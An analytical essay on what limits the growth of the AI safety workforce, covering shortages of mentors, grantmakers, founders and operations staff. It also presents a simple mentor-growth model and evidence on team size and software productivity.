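Giving mentors more time produces more researchers only if the people they train can then find work. Some people in AI safety think the field mainly lacks money, organisations, research managers, or operations and policy staff. Others think suitable people already apply but employers fail to hire them. The case for a general lack of money had become weak by late 2026, but there is reasonable evidence that experienced managers, grantmakers and operations staff are scarce. They are scarce for a similar reason to mentors, since beginners can rarely replace them without help from someone who knows the work.

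### What one more mentor would add

One way to find the binding constraint is to estimate how much more good research would result from adding a mentor, a post or a million dollars to the field. Suppose ten mentors each train three people a year, and employers have 36 posts a year for newcomers.

| Mentors | People trained | Posts | Newcomers in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 36 | 30 |
| 12 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
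| 14 | 42 | 36 | 36 |
| 14 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

The first two extra mentors train six more people, who all find posts. The next two train another six, but no posts are left, so six people wait or leave the field. Many young biomedical scientists did the same after the United States doubled the budget of its National Institutes of Health. If a funder then pays for six more posts, everyone has work. If the funder had created those posts at the start, when ten mentors were training 30 people, the posts would have stayed empty.

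A real field would reach the limit more gradually. With 42 candidates for 36 posts, employers could choose the better ones, so the last two mentors would still improve the research a little.

Nobody can run this experiment on AI safety, but there are signs of what is scarce. If posts stay open for months, the field probably lacks people rather than money. If good mentors have nobody to teach, it may lack stipends, office space or suitable applicants. Fast-rising pay for one kind of work suggests that employers are competing for the few people who can do it. If trained people leave because they cannot find jobs, there are too few posts. Any of these signs can be misleading. An employer may keep a post open by rejecting good applicants, and AI companies can push up researchers' pay for commercial reasons.

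The evidence on idle mentors counts somewhat against the mentor-scarcity view. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that mentorship was still the main bottleneck in AI safety. But he also said 275 people had applied to mentor in a single summer programme and MATS had to reject about 80 per cent of them. He thought at least a hundred of those rejected were good enough to recommend to other programmes. Some of them presumably found fellows there, and the rest had their own research to do. Still, MATS again seems to have run short of places before mentors, so Kidd's claim fits the supervision of junior employees better than it fits fellowships.

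### Money and paid posts

The case for a shortage of money was stronger in early 2024. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* found through interviews that organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of funds, and MATS fellows at the time named funding as one of their main obstacles. Because so many people are finishing fellowships in 2026, many of them will probably not find a research post soon.

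However, more funding does not quickly create jobs. Kidd recalled to Haimes that in the summer of 2022 funding was plentiful and people came to the San Francisco Bay Area from all over to work on AI safety, but very few of them got jobs.

By 2026 Coefficient Giving, which probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, had more money than it could hand out. A staff member, lukeprog (2026), expected it to give about $1 billion for work on AI that year from its main donor alone. He wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that it lacked grantmakers, the people who investigate proposals and look for new projects to fund. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving routinely hired fewer grantmakers than it had planned. According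 to Żurek, only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work.

Much more money may be coming. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the AI company's seven co-founders had promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of its stock market debut that November. Many employees also plan to give, but most cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, since global health and animal charities hope for a share too. The field will need people to decide how to spend whatever it receives.

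In a reply to lukeprog, the blogger Scott Alexander doubted that a shortage of grantmakers was the real problem. He named five organisations that he thought could make good use of $10 million more, and pointed out that another funder hires temporary grantmakers who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. The answer was that some organisations want money from other donors, some are waiting for a busy grantmaker to look at them, and some could do useful work with more money but not useful enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Only the second group is held back by a shortage of staff. Applicants whose useful work falls below a funder's high standard are short of money, even though the funder has plenty.

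Another commenter estimated that if about 50 grantmakers serve some 1,400 workers, each has only 28 people to look after, which did not seem like many. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the hard part was creating work that did not yet exist, by finding a founder and helping to set up an organisation, and that this took far longer than renewing a grant. The disagreement is about how much better the slower grants are, and neither side offered figures for that.

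Grantmakers, like Penrose's managers, have to train their successors. Coefficient Giving has hired recent graduates who soon directed large sums, but lukeprog wrote that it could hire only so many before it needed more experienced people to manage them. Its technical AI safety team had tripled within a year. Żurek guesses that growing faster would lower the quality of the work, though no funder has told her so.

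### Founders and new organisations

*AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) argued that the field has too few people who start organisations. Applications to mentor at MATS were growing by 50 per cent a year, but the number of researchers working in the field was growing by only 25 per cent. At 25 per cent a year, the field would be about six times as large after eight years, and Kidd wanted it to be between ten and a hundred times as large. A founder can help more than an additional researcher can, because a new organisation creates jobs for many people.

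Kidd blamed the shortage partly on status, since researchers in AI safety tend to have more prestige and higher pay than people who build organisations. He also thought that the caution that makes people worry about AI may not suit them to starting a company, and that funders had sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. Kidd, himself a founder, admitted that he had less evidence for these opinions than he would have liked. The growth rates are not decisive either, because applications to MATS may have risen simply because it has become better known.

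One reader objected that anyone who only wants the field to grow could join an existing organisation such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which can take on many people. Kidd replied that a great founder would still add more by starting something new. Another reader, commenting on *AI safety undervalues founders*, advised people to get some experience in the field before founding an organisation, since founders constantly have to judge which work is worth doing, have no mentor to defer to, and often get no clear sign when they are wrong. Someone else asked whether Apollo Research, a well-known organisation that tests AI models, had anyone highly experienced when it began.

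If founders do need that much judgement, the shortage of founders is partly a shortage of experienced researchers. Experienced researchers who start organisations will also have less time to mentor.

Żurek found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. She guessed that people start a few tens of AI safety organisations a year, and she knew of no incubator (a programme that helps new organisations start) that had reported a lack of promising applicants. But funders have trouble finding founders for particular projects. According to lukeprog, dozens of projects that Coefficient Giving wanted to fund still needed someone to start them. He also thought grantmakers could find more founders by spending more time looking, and much of their success so far had come from people outside their own networks. If so, hiring more grantmakers would relieve the shortage of founders as well as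 the shortage of grantmakers.

### Managers, operations staff and policy staff

A founder can keep track of eight people's work without much help. According to yams and colleagues, an organisation tends to need Amplifiers by the time it has about 20 staff. Amplifiers is MATS's term for people who are best at managing researchers and projects. Without them, a growing organisation may have to stop hiring even if its researchers have time to mentor.

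Many people outside AI safety already have these skills, but in 2024 too few of them were moving into the field to meet demand. A field can solve this recruitment problem faster than a shortage of people who need years of specialised training. MATS's research managers came from universities, data science, consulting, product management and technology start-ups.

Operations staff keep an organisation running, from payroll to hiring. Żurek says employers can usually hire outsiders for finance and legal work, but tend to want someone who knows AI safety to run programmes or look after staff. Senior posts, such as head of operations, are the hardest to fill. One such vacancy may prevent several researchers from starting work if it leaves nobody to run the hiring process or manage a larger team's budget.

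Some field-builders blame the training programmes for a shortage of staff outside research. In spring 2026 Kairos and Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, counted over 20 research fellowships but only about seven programmes for other kinds of work, with some 300 places in total, less than a sixth of the number in research. By their account, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five are qualified. They concluded that general staff were the field's binding constraint. Both were about to launch a programme to train such staff, so they had an interest in that conclusion.

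The imbalance could waste ability as well as leave posts empty. A student who would make an excellent manager sees a clear route into research and none into management, so she applies for research fellowships. She may leave the field if she is rejected, or spend years on research and end up running an organisation anyway. An experienced recruiter who read this argument disagreed in part, saying he could teach a technically able person to manage people adequately but could not teach a manager with a business degree enough about the research to set its priorities. His objection applies to people who lead research teams, but hardly at all to finance directors.

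Not every organisation has this problem. The leader of one small, established research group did not consider operations one of the group's main difficulties, because it had filled its latest vacancy through a personal recommendation. MATS hires only 2 or 3 per cent of applicants for its operations posts and is very happy with the people it gets.

Policy work has other barriers, which mentoring cannot remove. Jobs may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or residence in Washington or Brussels. Żurek counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance, and at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for. She was least confident in this part of her review because policy organisations publish so little about whom they need.

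### Experienced applicants who cannot get in

Posts stay empty even though many experienced people are trying to enter the field. Interviews published in 2026 covered 18 professionals who were trying to move into AI safety, with 15 years' experience on average, and seven people who led organisations or worked on recruitment. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. Posts still stayed open for months, and some employers said they would rather leave one empty than hire the wrong person.

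One senior applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people on the hiring side described questions about an applicant's values that mainly tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events someone had attended and which terms they used. A hospital administrator who cares a great deal about the risks of AI could easily fail these questions. One hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 applicants per round who seemed ready for the next stage, so suitable people were not obviously scarce, at least in that organisation.

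These interviews probably overstate the problem, because most of the professionals had responded to an earlier article on the same subject, which would have appealed most to people having trouble. Employers also have some reason for caution. One organisation found that applicants with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly on trial work, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well. This suggests that employers should rely more on trials and less on a long career or the right vocabulary.

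People also disagree about how much an outsider needs to learn. In an earlier round of interviews, several people at AI safety organisations said that a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field in weeks, and one organisation had hired someone with no background in AI safety who did so. A former head of a small AI safety group doubted that this was possible for most general posts without a lot of individual mentoring. If he is right, better hiring would require more time from people who already know the field, though a good programme manager could do much of this teaching instead of a senior researcher.

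### Organisations that have room but cannot hire

Headcount rules at some of the larger organisations came up in the MATS interviews. Under such rules, a team may have money, work and experienced researchers with time to teach, and still have to turn away someone it wants. A senior executive could change that, but a donation or another fellowship programme would not.

MATS does not report how many organisations were in this position or how many people they could have trained. The number may matter because large AI companies employ many of the field's experienced researchers. A company may be able to get round its own limit by taking on fellows for a few months, but the fellows would still need permanent jobs afterwards.

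### Which shortages can exist together

Some of these explanations contradict each other. If the main funder has too few grantmakers to spend its money, the field as a whole is not short of money, although a group whose work that funder will not support may be. Kairos and Constellation believe that posts stay empty because nobody suitable applies, while many of the mid-career applicants believe that employers fail to recognise suitable people who do. An employer could find out which is true by giving paid trial work to a few applicants it would normally reject on paper.

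Most of the other shortages can exist at the same time, and relieving one may expose the next. Suppose an organisation of 20 people cannot grow because its founder manages everyone. It hires a manager and can now offer six junior posts, but its two senior researchers have time to supervise only three more people. The organisation can fill three of the posts because it hired a manager, but it needs more mentors to fill the rest. A large company with a fixed headcount and a small charity with no operations staff will face different constraints, so a single answer for the whole field is likely to be wrong for many organisations.

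### Attempts to widen the supply

Research managers are the most established way to make mentors' time go further, because they free mentors to concentrate on scientific questions. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026), a job advertisement from August, describes plans to double the organisation's team and fill more than 40 posts a year. MATS has taken on more fellows, and mentors' ratings of them have not fallen, but the number of mentors also rose, so it is hard to tell how much research managers contributed.

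Remote, part-time programmes such as SPAR can use people who could not mentor full-time or move to California, and they give new mentors practice. Kidd told Haimes that many MATS fellows had led projects at SPAR or AI Safety Camp, a similar programme, during or soon after their fellowship. But he thinks people develop much faster as researchers when they work in person, partly because they meet many others in the field. Kairos's count of former participants in full-time jobs shows that some enter the field, but it doesn't measure how well remote mentoring prepared them.

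Efforts to recruit senior people from elsewhere have had less success so far. Żurek lists several organisations that advise experienced professionals or run events for them, such as Successif and High Impact Professionals, but she thinks the field still lacks a way to bring in such people in large numbers. Of the 18 professionals interviewed, three had won a grant or a paid fellowship to help them change career. Five had turned to projects of their own, and seven said they could no longer keep trying.

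To train general staff, Kairos and Constellation started the Generator Residency, which planned to give 15 to 30 people three months of projects and mentoring in the summer of 2026. The organisers hoped that most of those who wanted a job would have one within a year of finishing, so the programme can first be judged against that goal in the summer of 2027.

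## How fast a field can grow if it trains its own mentors

If every mentor trained two people a year and those trainees could immediately become mentors, a field with 100 mentors would have 300 a year later. Real fields grow far more slowly, because many trainees leave or never learn to guide others, and the rest need years before they can. A short formula shows how much each of these factors matters. It applies to a field where only the number of mentors limits growth, so there are always enough applicants and everyone who finishes training can find a post.

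### A model with four numbers

Suppose each mentor takes on m new trainees a year, and a share p of them (retention) become mentors L years after they start (maturation time). Mentors retire, change field or stop teaching at a rate d. The formula gives g, the rate at which the number of mentors grows once growth is steady.

This example uses m = 2, p = 0.3, L = 4 and d = 0.05, which are round numbers for illustration, not measurements. A hypothetical field has 100 mentors today and had 43 four years ago. Those 43 took on 86 trainees that year, and 30 per cent of those trainees, about 26 people, are becoming mentors this year. Five mentors leave, so the field gains 21. Continuously compounded growth of 21 per cent a year would also take a field from 43 mentors to 100 in four years, so the field can keep growing at this rate.

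In symbols, let M(t) be the number of mentors at time t. Then:

rate of change of M(t) = p m M(t − L) − d M(t)

The first term counts the people who started training L years ago and are now becoming mentors, and the second counts the mentors who leave. If the field grows steadily at rate g, it had M(t) e^(−gL) mentors L years ago. Putting that into the equation and dividing by M(t) gives:

g + d = p m e^(−gL)

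The left side is the number of new mentors the field needs each year for every mentor it has, and the right side is the number that training supplies. The formula is hard to rearrange for g, but trial and error works. At g = 0.21, the left side is 0.26, and the right side is 0.6 × 0.43, which is also 0.26. Because g is a continuous rate, 0.21 means growth of about 23 per cent a year. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by g, or about 3.3 years.

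| Field | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| The example (m = 2, p = 0.3, L = 4, d = 0.05) | 0.21 | 3.3 years |
| Mentors leave twice as fast (d = 0.10) | 0.19 | 3.7 years |
| Maturation takes half as long (L = 2) | 0.29 | 2.4 years |
| Each mentor takes twice as many trainees (m = 4) | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| Twice the share become mentors (p = 0.6) | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
| L = 2 and m = 4 together | 0.44 | 1.6 years |

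### Why doubling the trainees does not double growth

If each mentor takes on four trainees a year instead of two, the field's growth rate rises by less than half, from 0.21 to 0.30. This year's new mentors began training four years ago, and the faster a field grows, the smaller it was then relative to its present size. At a growth rate of 0.21, the field four years ago was 43 per cent of its present size, compared with 30 per cent at a rate of 0.30. Each mentor trained twice as many people, but there were fewer mentors relative to the field's present size, which partly offset the gain.

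Because of the delay, a change also takes time to affect growth. If every mentor in the example doubled their intake tomorrow, the number of mentors would keep growing at 0.21 for four years. Growth would then jump to about 0.47 as the first of the larger intakes matured, before settling towards 0.30. A funder would therefore think the change had failed if they judged it after three years, and would greatly overestimate its lasting effect if they judged it after five.

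The formula depends only on the product of retention and the number of trainees, so doubling either has the same effect. Doubling the intake requires twice as much teaching, whereas keeping twice as many of the present trainees may require only jobs for them. Shortening maturation from four years to two speeds growth almost as much as doubling either one.

Maturation time depends on what a mentor must be able to do. Someone may be ready to guide a beginner's short project after a single fellowship. With L = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, growth would be 0.37, and the field would double in under two years. If people need eight years to acquire the research taste that a mentor should pass on, growth would be 0.14, and doubling would take almost five years.

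The formula can also be used to check growth targets, such as Ryan Kidd's hope that AI safety will be ten to a hundred times as large in eight years. Tenfold growth needs g = 0.29, which the example field could reach if each mentor took between three and four trainees a year. Hundredfold growth needs g = 0.58, which would require about 21 new trainees per mentor every year. To grow that fast, a field would have to turn trainees into mentors much sooner or find mentors elsewhere.

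### People who arrive already experienced

Lateral entry adds a fixed number of mentors a year, whatever the size of the field. With the example's numbers, training adds about ten mentors a year, after departures, to a field of 50. If ten experienced researchers also join each year and can mentor immediately, growth roughly doubles. In a field of 1,000 mentors, training adds about 210 a year, so the same ten newcomers increase growth by only about 5%.

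The early arrivals have a lasting effect because they train people too. In the long run, the field that started with 50 mentors ends up about 47 per cent larger than it would have been without them, or almost two years ahead. The field that started with 1,000 ends up about 2 per cent larger, or six weeks ahead. In both fields, the growth rate eventually returns to 0.21. It would stay higher only if the number of lateral entrants grew along with the field.

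Research on carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes made of carbon atoms, seems to have started with a large group of people who were essentially ready to contribute. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, adapted a model of epidemics to the growth of six fields. In their version, people who meet a new idea spend some time as apprentices, then publish on it and can pass it on, and eventually stop. The best fit for nanotubes had about 500 people already in the apprentice stage in 1991, because many scientists had been working on similar forms of carbon. The other five fields started with six or fewer apprentices, and nanotubes became the largest field. The figure of 500 is an estimate, though, from fitting a curve to the number of authors.

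A few programmes now try to bring senior people into AI safety. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a paid Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and M3, a fellowship for senior security professionals that came out of the Generator Residency. People who need such a programme before they can mentor count as mentors in the model only after they finish it, and until then they take up some of the current mentors' time.

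### The reproductive number of professors

In epidemiology, the basic reproductive number, R0, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects in a population where nobody is immune. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, applied it to professors, defining a professor's R0 as the number of PhD students who graduate under that professor over a career. If the number of professors' posts stays constant, only one of those graduates can take the post the professor leaves.

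An American engineering professor trains an average of about eight PhD graduates over a career, so about one graduate in eight could expect a tenured or tenure-track post. Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, calculated this by dividing each year's PhD graduates by the number of tenured and tenure-track professors and multiplying by 20, an average career in years. The figure averaged 8.1 between 2006 and 2021, rising until 2014 and staying roughly level since. Differences between branches of engineering are less reliable. Environmental engineering had the highest figure, 17.3, but some universities report its staff under civil engineering, and combining the two fields gives 6.3.

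If each professor graduates more than one PhD over a career, there will be a shortage of posts unless the number of posts keeps growing. For every 100 engineering professors, about 40 PhDs graduate each year and about five professors retire. To give every graduate a professorship, universities would have to increase the number of posts by about 35% a year, which no budget could sustain for long.

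A number above one does less harm if many graduates don't want to become professors. Discover Magazine objected that Larson and his co-authors treat every PhD graduate as a would-be professor, and argued that supply and demand must therefore balance at a number higher than one, perhaps much higher. Roy and colleagues cite a survey of 3,253 graduate students in which fewer than half wanted a long-term academic career. If the same is true of engineers, there would still be up to four candidates for each post.

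The example field will eventually have the same problem. Its mentors stay for an average of 20 years and each take on 40 trainees, 12 of whom become mentors. While the field keeps doubling every 3.3 years, it needs all 12. If its funding levelled off, it would need only one, to replace the mentor, and the other 11 would be able to mentor but have no post. A shortage of mentors can therefore become a shortage of posts even if the field trains people in the same way.

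American science as a whole seems to have reached that stage long ago. *Consistent churn of early career researchers* (Boothby, Milojević and colleagues, 2022) used the publication records of 3.5 million researchers to estimate how many entered and left between 1990 and 2010. About 11 per cent published their last paper in any given year, and 1.26 people entered for each one who left, which gives growth of about 3 per cent a year (0.11 × 0.26). Chemistry lost 13 per cent of its researchers a year and the earth and space sciences only 7 per cent, yet they grew at similar rates, about 2 and 3 per cent, because chemistry took in more new people for its size. The paper suggests that funding, facilities or other limits held growth down, and that fields differed in how they staffed themselves within those limits. A field limited in this way would mostly recruit fewer people if it kept more of its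 researchers, rather than grow faster.

The 11 per cent is too high to use for d, the rate at which mentors leave, because people in their first years of publishing left fastest, and half of all researchers had been publishing for five years or less. Astronomy has grown a little faster than American science as a whole. *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026) reports that the number of astronomy authors worldwide has grown by 4.3 per cent a year since 1975, or a doubling every 16 years.

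### How fast AI safety has grown

AI safety has grown much faster than that, but nobody knows its rate precisely. The most detailed count, which found about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, covers about 70 technical organisations and 45 others. A curve fitted to its figures for technical staff rises by 21 per cent a year. Comparing the count with the same analyst's estimate for 2022, which included about 300 technical staff, gives higher rates of 26 per cent a year for technical staff and 40 per cent for the whole field.

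Neither method is very reliable. The later count included organisations that the earlier one had missed, so some of the apparent growth comes from better searching. The fitted curve makes growth look too slow, because it assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it was founded, which overstates the field's size in its early years. Readers of the count also pointed out that it omits many people who work on safety at universities or in China without belonging to an organisation known for it. It listed one academic centre with ten technical staff, but a member estimated about 18. In a newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that everyone focused on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

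Paper counts give much higher growth rates, though they disagree. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 AI safety papers at the conferences it studied in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, roughly doubling every year. *Brainrot* (2026) found about 600 at leading AI conferences in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025, or growth of about 50 per cent a year. The two used different definitions and sets of conferences, and *Whose Safety?* counted only 160 papers in 2023, far fewer than *Brainrot* counted for the year before. The discussion of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, the 2022 estimate, mentions a third count, of preprints and posts on a specialist forum, which rose from under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. Staff counts are closer to what the model describes, because a machine learning researcher who writes one safety paper adds to the paper counts without joining the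 field's staff, and may never need a mentor in it.

### Why a matching growth rate would prove nothing

The example field grows by 23 per cent a year, which is close to the 21 to 26 per cent estimated for technical AI safety staff. It would be a mistake to conclude that mentors limit the growth of AI safety, or that the example's numbers are right. Very different fields grow at the same rate:

| Trainees per mentor each year | Share who become mentors | Years to mature | Growth rate g | g if people matured in half the time |
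|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 30% | 4 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 35% | 8 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

A field with plenty of mentors would also grow at 0.21 if its funders increased the number of posts at that rate. The growth rate alone can't distinguish it from a field short of mentors, although faster training would help the field short of mentors far more. *The Evolution of the Peridynamics Community in Its First Quarter Century* (2026) reports that the number of people who have published on peridynamics, a theory used to model how materials crack, tripled between 2019 and 2024. That is growth of about 25 per cent a year, but we can't tell from it whether the field was short of mentors, money or interest.

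Even a close fit over many years would not settle the matter. *The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005) fitted three models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, the drawings physicists use to organise calculations about particles. For the Soviet Union between 1952 and 1959, all three models came within about 1.5 authors of the data on average, but their estimates of how many physicists each user would win over were about 6, 53 and 19. The second model also estimated that people took seven or eight months to learn the method, although most of the papers came from graduate students who had trained for a few years. The later study of six fields similarly noted that more data, such as records of PhD theses, would be needed to tell whether a field grew by recruiting new people or by converting those already nearby.

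To test this properly, researchers would measure the four numbers separately, including the still unknown share of former fellows who supervise others, and see whether they predict the growth rate. They could also check whether a year in which mentors take on unusually many trainees leads to unusually many new mentors about L years later, as it should if a shortage of mentors limits growth.

### What the model leaves out

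The formula treats m, p and L as independent, so it implies that a field can always grow faster by giving each mentor more trainees. But employers told MATS that supervision gets worse once a senior researcher has too many juniors. Suppose that doubling the intake to four a year cuts the share who become mentors from 30 to 20 per cent and adds a year to their training. Growth then rises only from 0.21 to 0.22, although each mentor takes on twice as many trainees. If the share falls to 15 per cent, growth does not rise even if training takes no longer.

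In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd disputes that fast growth would dilute the field's quality. He argues that funders and advanced programmes can keep their standards high, and that most able people are still outside the field, so the average newcomer need not be worse. Even if the average did fall, he expects a larger field to achieve more. These are reasonable answers to concerns about who gets in, but they do not address the possibility that good newcomers will learn less because their mentors are too busy.

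Averages can also mislead. Suppose half the mentors take three trainees a year and half take one, and that 40 per cent of trainees become mentors in one half and 20 per cent in the other. The averages are still two trainees and 30 per cent, as in the example, but the field grows at 0.23 if the better teachers take three trainees and at 0.19 if they take one. In a small field, one or two people may do much of the successful teaching, and the growth rate then depends heavily on whether they stay.

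The model also assumes that people learn only from mentors, but trainees teach one another too. Nearly everyone who used Feynman diagrams in the early years had first been in repeated contact with other users, and historians know of only one case in which a few physicists learned them well enough from texts alone. But over 80 per cent of the early users were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, who learned the method from one another as well as from teachers. Trainees can explain a technique long before they can guide someone's choice of problems. If their help let each mentor in the example take on three trainees a year instead of two, with no loss of quality, growth would rise from 0.21 to 0.26 and the field would double in 2.6 years.

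## What a newcomer costs the people already at work

A model of how fast mentors multiply leaves out the work they give up to teach. Software teams provide some of the best evidence on this lost work, because their records show who wrote each piece of code and when. The best-known statement of the problem is Fred Brooks's maxim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The evidence supports his reasons better than the maxim itself. Newcomers do take time from experienced colleagues, and each person tends to produce less in a larger team, but extra people usually delay a project only if they join near its end.

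### Why extra people help less than expected

In the 1970s, managers estimated software jobs in man-months, a man-month being the work one person does in a month. By this measure, three people could finish a 12-man-month job in four months, and twelve people could finish it in one. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks accepted man-months as a measure of a job's cost but not of how long it would take. Twelve people can pick cotton twelve times as fast as one because they hardly need to talk to each other. Programmers need to talk because their parts of the program have to work together.

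When someone joins a project, a colleague has to explain the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work. Brooks assumed that this burden grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. The team also has to divide the work again, which wastes some of the work already done and requires more testing when the parts are combined.

Communication can grow much faster than the team. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who need to talk, so doubling a team from five to ten people raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Few teams need every pair to coordinate, and a good manager divides the work so that most pairs don't have to. But any extra communication lasts as long as the team does, even though a newcomer needs training only once.

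### A three-person project that gains two people

In an example from Brooks, three people have four months to do a job of 12 man-months, with a checkpoint at the end of each month. They reach the first checkpoint after two months instead of one. If only the first month's work was underestimated, 9 man-months remain. Finishing in the two months left would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two.

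One of the original three spends the third month training the recruits. The other two do 2 man-months of work, which leaves 7 man-months. The team now has five trained people and one month until the deadline, so it can do only 5 of the 7. Brooks concluded that the project would finish after five months, just as late as if nobody had joined.

Training alone does not produce that result. Five people can do 7 man-months of work in 1.4 months, so they would finish after 4.4 months. They would need the full five months only if redividing the work and the extra testing added another 3 man-months. Brooks expected these to add substantial work but gave no figure.

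| People added after month 2 | Extra work besides training | Finish | Total man-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 months | 15 |
| Two | None | 4.4 months | 18 |
| Two | 3 man-months | 5 months | 21 |
| Four | None | 4 months | 20 |

In every case the larger team costs more, but it does not always finish later. Whether it does depends heavily on how long newcomers take to learn compared with how much work is left. If the two recruits needed only a week, the team would finish just on time, apart from any extra testing. If they needed more than two months, training alone would make the project later than if nobody had joined.

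Brooks also considered the case where the manager had underestimated every part of the job equally. Then 18 man-months of work would remain, and she would need to add six people even before allowing for their training. He recommended setting a later date or cutting the job down instead. Otherwise she will miss another checkpoint at the end of the third month and be tempted to hire again.

### McConnell's and Meyer's objections

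The software engineer Steve McConnell had often repeated Brooks's law before he turned against it in *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999). He called the month of training in the example "absurdly conservative", arguing that three people could not have done so much in two months that a recruit would need a month to learn it. But he offered no measurements of training time either, and recruits may have to learn a technology or a whole subject as well as the project's existing code.

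His point about deadlines is harder to answer. He described a team that plans to finish in 12 months. In month 9 the developers think they are three-quarters done and turn down an offer of two more people. In month 11 they admit they will be late, so the manager adds two people and promises the software for month 14. It comes out in month 16 with features missing, and the developers blame the manager for breaking Brooks's law. But nobody knows when the original team would have finished. Month 14 may never have been realistic, and the recruits may have saved time.

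McConnell cited a survey in which the average business software project took 120 per cent longer than planned. Teams that underestimate by that much often have plenty of time for newcomers to learn the work and then contribute. He accepted that every project reaches a point after which adding people does harm, but thought it came much later than Brooks had suggested. He also mentioned advice from a NASA software laboratory to start with a few senior people and add others once they have settled most of the requirements and the overall design.

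Brooks introduced his law in 1975 with the words "oversimplifying outrageously", and twenty years later he still called it the best rough approximation. A rough rule can help a manager who is about to hire ten people three weeks before a release, even if it is wrong about most late projects.

Bertrand Meyer, a computer scientist writing in Communications of the ACM, thinks the law mostly describes what happens under bad management. He prefers a result that goes back to Barry Boehm's work on software costs and that McConnell set out in a 2006 book, drawing on several studies and cost models. According to that result, a manager can pay for more people to shorten the best schedule that a sound estimate would give, but by no more than about 25 per cent. If the best schedule is 12 months, adding programmers cannot bring it below nine.

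The studies Meyer describes differ on how much the extra speed costs. They examine how many people a project should have, so they do not directly test what happens when recruits join one that is already late. They do suggest that speeding up a single project gets increasingly expensive and that there is a hard limit to how fast it can go. A research field can partly avoid that limit by running many projects at once.

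### Output per person in open-source projects

Websites such as GitHub record every change that programmers, often volunteers, make to open-source projects. Researchers have used these records to study whether people get less done in larger teams, and two groups at ETH Zurich reached opposite conclusions.

*Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2019) compares the two studies, one of which was Sornette's own. In the rival study, Ingo Scholtes and colleagues examined 58 large projects with more than 30,000 contributors. They counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as part of the team, and measured how much text people changed each week. When a team was twice as large, each active developer changed about 22 per cent less. But team size explained only 8 per cent of the variation, so it was a poor guide to any particular team's productivity.

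Sornette and colleagues studied 164 projects, most of them smaller. They counted commits (saved sets of changes) over five-day periods. On average, when twice as many people were active, the project had about two and a half times as many commits. This advantage shrank as more people took part and disappeared at around 30 to 50 active contributors.

Sornette's group offered two explanations. One person's change may prompt others to make their own. Or, because a few people do most of the work in open-source projects, a larger group is more likely to include one of them. In that case, an ordinary newcomer would not make anyone else more productive. It is also possible that more people take part in busy weeks, such as those before a release, and that each does more than usual.

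Both sides suggested that they disagreed because they had studied different projects. Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* by applying each side's method to both sets of projects. They then repeated the analysis after correcting a likely bias in each method. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than the team.

| Projects | Sornette's method | Scholtes's method |
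|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 29 of 159 |
| Scholtes's | 55 of 58 | 0 of 58 |
| Sornette's, after correction | 134 of 148 | 65 of 150 |
| Scholtes's, after correction | 42 of 58 | 11 of 57 |

The choice of method mattered more than the choice of projects. Sornette's group averaged only the periods with a statistically clear result, which excluded many periods when team size made little difference. Scholtes's group counted from each project's first day. Founders often upload code they wrote earlier, which can make a small early team look extremely productive, so Gut and Goldman left out each project's first 330 days. After these corrections, the two methods still disagreed about nearly half of the projects.

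A larger study, which Scholtes co-wrote, supports Scholtes. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) chose 201 GitHub projects to cover the whole range of team sizes, from 2 people to 1,711. People in larger teams each produced less on all eight measures of output, which included commits, lines of code and the complexity of the changes. When a team doubled, average output per person was 22 to 30 per cent lower, after allowing for how much team members worked on each other's code.

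Even after a fall of that size, the doubled team produces 40 to 56 per cent more in total. This suggests diminishing returns, in which each extra person adds something, but less than the one before. If Brooks's law applied to these projects, total output would have fallen.

Gote and colleagues also found that people produced less when more of their changes were to other people's code. This fits Brooks's argument that coordination takes time. But people who worked on the code of many different colleagues tended to produce more. In small teams, the number of such colleagues rises as the team grows, so a researcher who studies mainly small projects could mistake this pattern for a benefit of team size.

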